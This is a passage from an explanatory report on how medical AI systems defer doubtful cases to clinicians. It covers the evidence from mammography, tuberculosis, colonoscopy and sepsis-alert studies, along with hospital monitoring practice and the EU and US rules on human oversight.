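| CoDoC with two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the last row, CoDoC reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000. By these figures, false alarms fell by about a fifth, but the paper's abstract gives a 25% reduction.

The AI gave more false alarms than the human reader for women over 70, and CoDoC handed over more of these women's cases even though it had no information about age. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC did not outperform the reader in that group. Deferral can't correct the AI's errors when it is confidently wrong about a group, because its scores then fall outside the deferral band.

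Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that read chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. They used records of 23,954 people from screening centres in Dhaka, half to fit CoDoC's rule and half to test it. For three products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read about a quarter to a third of the X-rays.

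For the other two products, CoDoC did no better than the AI alone. To find out whether a better rule existed, the researchers allowed up to ten separate bands of scores and fitted them directly to the test cases. Fitting to the test cases overstates how well a rule would do on new ones, so the result is an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve. That limit was barely above the AI's own performance. These were the two most accurate products, and both were much better than the radiologists. A rule that also used the patient's age or the image itself might still find cases worth handing over. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before deciding whether to set up deferral.

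### Verboom's hybrid reading

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested a deferral rule based on a separate measure of the AI's uncertainty. Their study, described in the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), covered 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women, taken between 2003 and 2018. The researchers used data from half of the women to set the cutoffs and data from the other half to test them.

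For each mammogram, the AI produced a probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that probability was. If the uncertainty was low, the AI's result stood, whether normal or recall. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers tried eight uncertainty measures, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025). The one they chose reflects how far the AI's average score for the most suspicious region is from a clear yes or no.

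| | Two radiologists | Hybrid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that radiologists read | 100% | 62% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI's answers were better when the uncertainty measure classed them as certain (AUROC 0.96) than when it classed them as uncertain (0.87). The AI would have missed only one of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It was an early cancer visible as small calcium deposits, and the radiologists had needed a third opinion because one of them had considered the mammogram normal.

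The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so the workload would fall less in a clinic with many such patients. Verboom also told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably won't apply directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

About 19% of the recalls would come from the AI alone, although most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggests radiologists could check these recalls too. By the figures above, that would add only four or five readings per 1,000 women.

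A simpler scheme lets the AI clear women with low scores but never recall anyone. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated this on 122,969 Norwegian examinations, which an AI had scored from 1 to 10. If the AI cleared examinations with scores of 1 to 5, radiologists would read half as many mammograms and cancer detection would fall only from 0.61% to 0.60% of women. If it cleared all examinations with scores below 10, detection would fall to 0.53%, a loss of about one detected cancer in eight.

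### StratCP

A hospital may prefer to start from the error rate it can tolerate. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method that lets the hospital set a limit, such as 5%, on the false discovery rate. This rate is the expected share of wrong answers among those the AI gives.

Suppose that in past cases the AI gave 100 patients a score above 0.9 and was wrong about 4 of them, and gave 160 a score above 0.8 and was wrong about 11. A 5% limit allows the higher cutoff, with 4% wrong, but not the lower one, with 6.9%. (The actual method also allows for chance, using a form of conformal prediction.)

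StratCP sends patients below the cutoff to a clinician, along with a conformal set of possible diagnoses for each. Because these cases are harder than average, it calibrates the sets only on past patients it would have deferred. It can also favour sets of clinically related diagnoses, such as neighbouring grades of an eye disease.

In a test on 39 eye conditions, StratCP acted on an average of 119 patients with an error rate of 4.8%, while ordinary conformal prediction acted on 98 with an error rate of 4.0%. The difference mattered more in brain tumours. When identifying tumours with an IDH mutation, the ordinary method was wrong in 9.6% of its answers, nearly double the limit, and StratCP in 4.6%. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate that skipping confirmatory tests could save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 for each case of one common brain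 tumour. They list prospective trials as future work.

A second paper, *Act or Defer*, applied StratCP to predictions from health records and found the largest gains for rarer and more serious conditions.

Like conformal coverage, the 5% limit is an average, so the error rate in some groups can be much higher. StratCP also doesn't account for the clinicians' skill, so it can send them cases they handle worse than the AI would.

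### What the simulations assume about clinicians

The CoDoC, Dutch and Norwegian simulations assume that clinicians decide the handed-over cases as if no AI existed. The researchers used clinicians' decisions from ordinary work as the decisions the same clinicians would make under deferral. Dvijotham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". The StratCP results cover only the set of possible diagnoses, not any clinician's decision.

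*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* makes an even stronger assumption, calculating an overall score as if an expert correctly diagnosed every patient sent to them. In the 1,000-case example, that would mean 960 correct answers instead of 910 or 890.

Under real deferral, a radiologist would know that the AI had set a case aside, and her list would contain only such cases. She might read them more carefully, see disease more readily or tire sooner. If clinicians' accuracy on doubtful cases fell from 75% in old records to 65% under deferral, the gain in the example would shrink from 30 patients to 10. If it fell below 60%, deferral would do harm.

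## What happens when an AI hands cases to clinicians?

When an AI withholds a doubtful answer and notifies clinicians, they avoid many of the errors the answer would have caused, but they may miss more disease than they would without AI. In three large breast screening studies, software cleared low-risk mammograms or guided how much effort radiologists spent on each mammogram, and cancer detection rose in all three. It is still unclear how years of reading mostly difficult cases would affect clinicians' skill.

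### A trial of abstention

The simulations in the previous section assumed that clinicians decide handed-over cases as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. As in their 2023 trial of a deliberately biased model, they used written cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none.

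The 259 clinicians came from hospitals in nine US states. Each diagnosed and chose treatments for nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the software replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". A clinician in this second group might see scores for heart failure and lung disease but none for pneumonia.

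The researchers chose which of the AI's predictions to hide because they wanted to study the clinicians' response, not a particular deferral rule. The AI had made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients. They hid 28 that were mostly wrong (10% accuracy) and showed the other 107 (91% accuracy). No real system could separate its right answers from its wrong ones that well, so the trial shows how clinicians respond when an AI's abstentions are nearly ideal.

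The results for the 28 questions were as follows.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, among patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Abstention recovered eight of the ten points lost to wrong predictions in diagnosis, but only five of the eleven lost in treatment. When the AI abstained, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses but missed more real ones than they did with no AI. The rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, but the 35% relative rise in missed treatments was.

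Whether this counts as success depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Roughly half of the 28 questions concerned a condition the patient had, so the totals here assume 100 questions where the condition was present and 100 where it was absent. If both errors count equally, clinicians make 66 errors without AI, 87 when shown the wrong predictions and 67 when the AI abstains, so abstention undoes nearly all the harm. But if a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, as in the previous section's example, the weighted totals are 417, 483 and 481, so abstention is hardly better than showing the wrong predictions.

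Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations for the extra misses. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to correctly answer a question beforehand showing they knew it didn't mean that. They may have favoured the conditions with visible scores because those came to mind more easily. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and led them to think slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

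The first two explanations fit the results better, because both predict more misses and fewer false diagnoses. Slower thinking would not obviously shift errors in that direction. The clinicians also rated the cases only slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, versus 1.17 without AI).

The evidence that abstention causes misses is weaker than it first appears. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between these and the later cases. The randomised comparison is between the two groups with AI, which missed almost the same share of diagnoses (44% and 46%) but differed more in false diagnoses (43% and 21%).

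The results also differed by profession. Among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training than physicians, diagnostic accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they saw the wrong predictions and was 66% when the AI abstained. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% with the wrong predictions and was 63% when the AI abstained. The trial was an online survey with a brief introduction to the software, and with more training clinicians might remember that they still have to consider a condition for which the AI gives no prediction.

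Hiding some predictions did not discourage clinicians from using the others. On the 107 questions where the AI was mostly right, clinicians were 80% accurate alone, 85% when they saw every prediction and 86% when the AI abstained on the other questions. Weighted by the number of questions in each set, clinicians' overall accuracy was about 77% without AI, 79% with all the predictions and 81% with abstention. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. Clinicians helped by an AI that abstained were therefore more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone, but the rule for abstaining was more accurate than any a hospital could obtain.

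### Does it help to know that the AI deferred?

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from a wildlife experiment. The images came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and many contained no animal. An AI scored each image for the presence of an animal and deferred the roughly 1% whose scores fell in an uncertain middle band. The researchers showed 198 people recruited online 80 of the deferred images, chosen so that the AI was correct on half of them. Each image came with one of four messages.

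| What people saw with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

The notice alone gave the best results, perhaps because people expected a difficult image and looked harder. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 42% of the time, compared with about 51% with the other messages. People and the AI tended to struggle with the same images. The prediction could therefore do little good when it was right, because most people already agreed with it, and could more easily mislead people when it was wrong, because they were mostly guessing.

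Two differences may explain why the notice helped here, while clinicians in the abstention trial did no better than when working alone. The wildlife AI withheld its whole answer, so there were no other scores to draw attention away from the missing one. The notice also appeared on only half of the images, although the AI had deferred all of them, so it could make an image stand out. A radiologist whose list contains only deferred cases would see the notice every time and might soon ignore it.

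Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to carry over to other data or to experts, although two wildlife specialists who took the same survey also did better with the notice. At least on accuracy, both experiments support hiding a doubtful prediction and telling people so, rather than showing it.

### Deferral and triage in breast screening

Three studies have tested related ideas in real screening programmes. Only the Spanish study used selective deferral in the strict sense. In Germany and Sweden, radiologists still read every mammogram, and the AI influenced how much effort they spent on each one.

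| | PRAIM (Germany) | Spanish study | MASAI (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI decided alone | Nothing | That low-risk mammograms were normal | Whether one or two radiologists would read |
| What radiologists read | Everything | About a third | Everything |
| Fall in reading workload | Not measured directly | 64% | 44% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, without and with AI | 5.7 and 6.7 | 6.3 and 7.3 | 5.0 and 6.4 |
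| Women recalled, without and with AI | 3.8% and 3.7% | 4.8% and 5.5% | 2.0% and 2.2% (interim) |

#### PRAIM

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and in the AI group at least one of them used software from the company Vara. The software tagged 59% of that group's mammograms as "normal". For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it provided what the researchers call a safety net, an alert that appeared only after the radiologist had read the mammogram and called it normal. The software did not label the rest.

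The safety net alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of them, of whom 204 had cancer, about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group. The alerts had a PPV of only 9%, but there were fewer than nine per 1,000 women, and they came while radiologists could still change their assessments. Nobody knows yet how many of the women whose alerts were rejected also had cancer.

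The "normal" tags are closer to deferral. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 on one that the AI left unclassified. With the software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among the 107,164 that the AI had classified as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000.

Radiologists may have missed some cancers by reading tagged mammograms quickly, as automation bias would predict. But the numbers are small, and radiologists recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group than in the control group (12 versus 11 per 1,000). If they had simply trusted the tag, we would expect them to have recalled fewer.

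Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This calculation counts the cancers that radiologists found in the tagged mammograms as missed, but doesn't include any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

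PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms it had labelled "normal", then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI software initially couldn't enlarge all four views at once. That put more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and several other methods supported their result.

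More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Results on interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, need two to three years of follow-up.

#### The Spanish study

Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 31,301 women screened in Spain between 2022 and 2024. The AI classed nearly two thirds of the mammograms as low risk, which counted as a normal result. Two radiologists read each remaining mammogram with the AI's support.

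This is the most direct of the three tests of deferral. The rise from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 was highly significant. With so few women, that is possible only if the researchers applied both strategies to the same mammograms. If so, the standard readers also looked at the low-risk mammograms, and any cancers they found there counted against the AI strategy.

The strategy recalled about seven more women per 1,000 and found one more cancer, so roughly six of the seven extra recalls were false alarms, about the same share of recalls as under standard reading. The increases in detection and recalls came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both rates stayed stable.

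Interval cancers are an especially important test of this kind of deferral. In routine use, nobody would read the low-risk mammograms, so a cancer the AI missed could be found only through symptoms or at a later screening.

#### MASAI

Of the three studies, only MASAI randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 Swedish women. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

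A single reader therefore handles some mammograms that contain cancer. In a Norwegian cohort, the same version of the AI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to almost the same share of interval cancers as before.

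Interval cancers did not increase despite fewer second readings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, as the confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may make treatment easier or save lives for some women, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

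In all three studies, the AI also helped radiologists with the mammograms it classified as suspicious. That help may account for more of the extra cancers found than the sorting does. The results support combining the two, but they don't show how well radiologists would do if the AI handed them its doubtful cases without an assessment, as it did in the abstention trial.

### Reading mostly suspicious cases

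Deferral changes the mix of cases a radiologist reads. By the Spanish figures, cancer would turn up in about 20 of every 1,000 mammograms on her list, up from 6, and she would recall about 15% of the women instead of 5%. Seeing cancer more often might keep her more alert, as people respond more readily to alarms that are often true, but it might also make her more likely to see cancer where there is none.

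Her reading time would also fall by less than the number of mammograms she reads. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the "normal" ones would cut the number of mammograms by 59% but the reading time by about 46%. She would have fewer easy cases to break up her remaining hours. If a manager set her daily quota by the old average reading time, she would have too little time for the cases that most need it.

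None of the three screening studies shows whether alertness changes over months or years of such work. Eisemann and colleagues point out that their radiologists were still learning to use the software and could behave differently as they got used to it.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

The best-known evidence that AI can erode clinicians' skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date.

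Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked only at examinations done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, so they had already learned to work without AI.

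The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, and more often men, which tends to raise it. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who had never used the AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, which suggests that the growths the endoscopists missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

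A journal comment quoted by Scimex called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue instead that endoscopists may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

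In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, as if they were waiting for its marks instead of searching.

In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the work as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials. They also warn that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, any trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because part of the measured difference will come from the doctors' decline.

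A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
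|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last periods. The AI had helped the less experienced endoscopists while they used it, but they apparently didn't learn much from it. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

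Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be a temporary change of habit that fades once endoscopists stop using the software. The choice of measure could also explain some of the difference, because the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish endoscopists may have become worse mainly at finding small growths.

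Other results are more reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, but there were only six of them. Sánchez calls the evidence for loss of skill an early signal, which seems right.

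Colonoscopy software is also an imperfect guide to the effects of deferral, because it assists with every examination. Under the Spanish arrangement, radiologists would still read suspicious mammograms daily and would lose practice mainly with ordinary ones. That loss may matter little to a radiologist who has already read a hundred thousand ordinary mammograms. But a trainee who sees only the mammograms the AI flags as suspicious might never learn how varied healthy breasts can look, which she would need to know if the software failed and radiologists had to read every mammogram.

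## What must hospitals and regulators do that clinicians cannot?

Hospitals must find out where an AI is unreliable on their own patients, because only they can pool enough cases to tell. They also set its thresholds, control how its output is displayed and can turn it off. Regulators can make vendors disclose things a hospital can't measure, such as the data a model was trained on. But as of December 2026, none of the main EU or US rules requires software to flag individual cases in which its answer is doubtful.

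A brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" for the AI's output. It warns that this arrangement assumes people review it effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### What a hospital can see

Suppose a hospital with 30,000 patients a year uses a sepsis alert, and 5% of its patients develop sepsis. Transplant patients make up 2% of the total, or 600 people, of whom 30 develop sepsis. If 60 doctors share these patients equally, each doctor sees ten transplant patients a year and one with sepsis every two years. That is too few for any doctor to learn how well the alert works in transplant patients, since even a severe weakness takes several cases to notice.

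The hospital has 30 cases after one year. If the alert caught 18 of them, its sensitivity in this group is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 78%. That rules out a vendor's claim of 90% but not one of 70%. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their records would have 300 cases and an interval of about 54% to 66%. However, a pooled figure could hide differences between hospitals, which were large for Epic's sepsis model.

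### Testing the model before anyone sees it

A hospital should first run the model silently, scoring real patients without showing anyone the scores. This can reveal a badly chosen threshold before it affects anyone. In the silent run at two London breast screening services described earlier, the AI flagged two to three times as many women as the first human readers did.

How long a silent run must last depends on how soon the correct diagnosis can be confirmed, which takes days for sepsis but years for some breast cancers. A hospital can save time by running the model on stored scans if they came from machines the hospital still uses. A silent run cannot show how clinicians will respond to the model's output, because they don't see it.

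Next, the hospital should measure misses and false alarms separately by ward, scanner model and software version, as well as by age, sex and ethnicity. An algorithm that groups similar cases may find other groups in which the AI performs poorly that nobody thought to check.

The hospital should also measure its clinicians' accuracy in the same groups, because where the AI is weak, clinicians should use their own judgment only if they are more accurate than the AI. The best time to do this is during the silent run, because once clinicians are using the AI, the hospital can no longer tell from their decisions what they would have decided without it.

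Small groups are the main difficulty. A hospital that checks many groups may also find one in which the AI performs poorly just by chance. A sensible precaution is to treat a poor result as provisional and check it again on patients from the next few months.

### Setting thresholds and hiding weak answers

The hospital can use the results of the silent run to choose its own threshold. Suppose it has these two options for the sepsis alert across its 1,500 cases a year.

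| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 12 | 25 |
| Alerts per year | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 900 | 1,125 |
| Alerts per case caught | 5 | 8 |

The lower threshold adds 4,500 alerts and finds 225 more cases, so staff would check 20 extra alerts for each extra case. The average number of alerts per case caught rises by only three, which understates the added work. Whether the extra cases are worth that work depends on how busy staff are and how many of those cases they would have caught anyway, which the hospital can also measure during the silent run.

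A threshold can't help if the model ranks patients badly, and the hospital has to choose it again after each model update. Separate thresholds for small groups are unreliable. If there are only 30 cases of sepsis among transplant patients, a threshold set to catch 60% of them depends on the 18th-highest score among those cases.

The hospital then has to decide where to label the AI's answer as unreliable and where to hide it. Software can apply these decisions because it already has the patient's age, ward and scanner model. That way, clinicians don't have to remember the groups of cases where the AI is unreliable, or recognise them when they are busy.

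Hiding the AI's answer makes sense where the AI is clearly less accurate than the hospital's clinicians. If it is only slightly less accurate, a label may be enough. In the abstention trial, clinicians avoided many errors when the AI withheld answers that were mostly wrong, but they may also have missed more disease. When an answer is hidden, clinicians should therefore see a notice that the AI has not assessed the patient for that condition, with the reason.

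None of this helps with groups that nobody can describe, or with the scattered errors in groups where the AI is usually right.

### Recording decisions and outcomes

After launch, the hospital needs a log of each case that includes the AI's answer, the model version, whether the answer appeared on screen, and the clinician's first opinion and final decision. The first opinion is needed to tell whether the AI changed her mind.

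To save time, a hospital could ask for first opinions in only a random 5% of cases. That would still give 1,500 records a year in the example, enough to estimate how often clinicians as a whole drop a right answer or keep a wrong one. Those records would include only about 30 transplant patients, so the hospital might sample more heavily from groups where the AI is known to be less reliable.

Even a simple log can show how much human review changes outcomes, which nobody would know without a record. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and human review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These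 reversals don't prove the AI was wrong, since it may have passed doubtful requests to a person.

Logs can also do harm if managers use them to judge individuals. A clinician who knows that her hospital counts her overrides has a reason to agree with the AI even when she doubts it.

Linking the log to outcomes shows whether the clinician or the model was right, but treatment can distort the result. Suppose an alert flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would get worse without treatment, so its true PPV is 50%. If staff prevent 60 of those 100 from getting worse, only 40 of the 200 will get worse, and the PPV will appear to be 20%. Effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate than it is. If the developer then retrained the model on these records, it would learn to rate such patients as low risk.

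A hospital can reduce this problem by using evidence that treatment doesn't erase, such as a biopsy or a blood culture taken before antibiotics. It can have experts review a sample of charts. It can also introduce the alert on randomly chosen wards first, as the SCREEN trial did, and compare them with the wards that don't have it yet.

Outcomes may also be missing for patients the AI cleared, so the hospital would have to arrange a second reading for a random sample of them.

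### The COVID-19 alert surge

Hospitals should decide in advance when to switch an AI tool off, because a model can behave differently when the patients change, even if the software has not. Researchers call this dataset shift or drift.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model changed when COVID-19 arrived. They lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

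| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the first row to the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses had reported receiving too many.

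Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the loss of healthier patients can explain only part of the rise in the alert rate. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14%, well below the observed 21%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker new patients, the way the model scored COVID-19, or both.

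Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a short-staffed hospital. Many hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so it was poorly suited to a virus.

The figures suggest what a hospital should monitor. In the eight weeks before the first case, 9% to 10% of patients had an alert, and the daily total ranged from 863 to 983. Two weeks after the first case, the percentage had jumped to 15%, but the total was only 6% above its earlier maximum. A hospital that tracked only the total could easily have missed the change for another week. (These are combined figures for 24 hospitals. A small hospital's numbers would vary more, so a strict limit would often trigger for no good reason.)

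A written plan could require a review if the percentage of patients with alerts stays more than 50% above normal for several days, and a pause if a quick check of charts finds that few of the alerts are useful. It should also cover a broken data feed, an unannounced update and a drop in sensitivity. Somebody on duty at night needs the authority to act on the plan.

Alert counts won't reveal every failure, because a model that starts missing one kind of patient while raising more false alarms about another could produce as many alerts as before. Switching the tool off also carries a risk. Staff who have learned to relax when there is no alert may keep doing so unless they know the system is no longer monitoring patients.

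### What the rules require

The three sets of rules that bear most directly on reliance are the EU's AI Act, US guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device, and US requirements for labels on predictive tools in health records.

| | On groups where the AI is weak | On the individual case | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Instructions must give performance for specific groups where appropriate | Staff must be able to disregard or override the output | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
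| US device guidance | Recommends disclosing groups with untested or highly variable performance | Recommends flagging missing or unexpected data | Final, but not binding |
| US model labels | Must state known risks, limits and out-of-scope uses | Nothing | Requirement ends on 28 December 2026 |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

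Awareness is a weak safeguard, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed. Being able to override an answer also doesn't help a clinician who can't tell that it is wrong. The Act's requirement to report performance for specific groups may be more useful, though the qualifier "where appropriate" makes it debatable when reporting is required.

The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to trained people, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for mammography, where some missed cancers appear two or three years later.

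These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that this law was in effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, which include medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before the rules apply.

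#### The FDA's guidance

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as heart tracings, which rules out most radiology AI. It must also let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on its advice.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data and validation results in plain language, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. It also recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data about the individual patient. That is the closest any of the three sets of rules comes to a warning about a particular case, but a model can easily be wrong about a patient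 whose data are complete.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA says that automation bias also increases in these situations. For instance, a tool that estimates someone's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is not. Software that detects sepsis from real-time data also remains a regulated device, according to Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time critical".

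The distinction makes sense because people check unreliable alarms less when they are busy. Its weakness is that the exemption depends on whether clinicians can review a recommendation, not on whether they do or would find the mistake. In several of the experiments described earlier, participants accepted wrong advice even though they had the full written case in front of them.

#### Labels on predictive tools

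Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software in the US have had to provide 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis score. These include who funded the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows that developers must also list uses the tool is not intended for.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has abolished the requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 28 December 2026. The rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. That duty included monitoring them for drift, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

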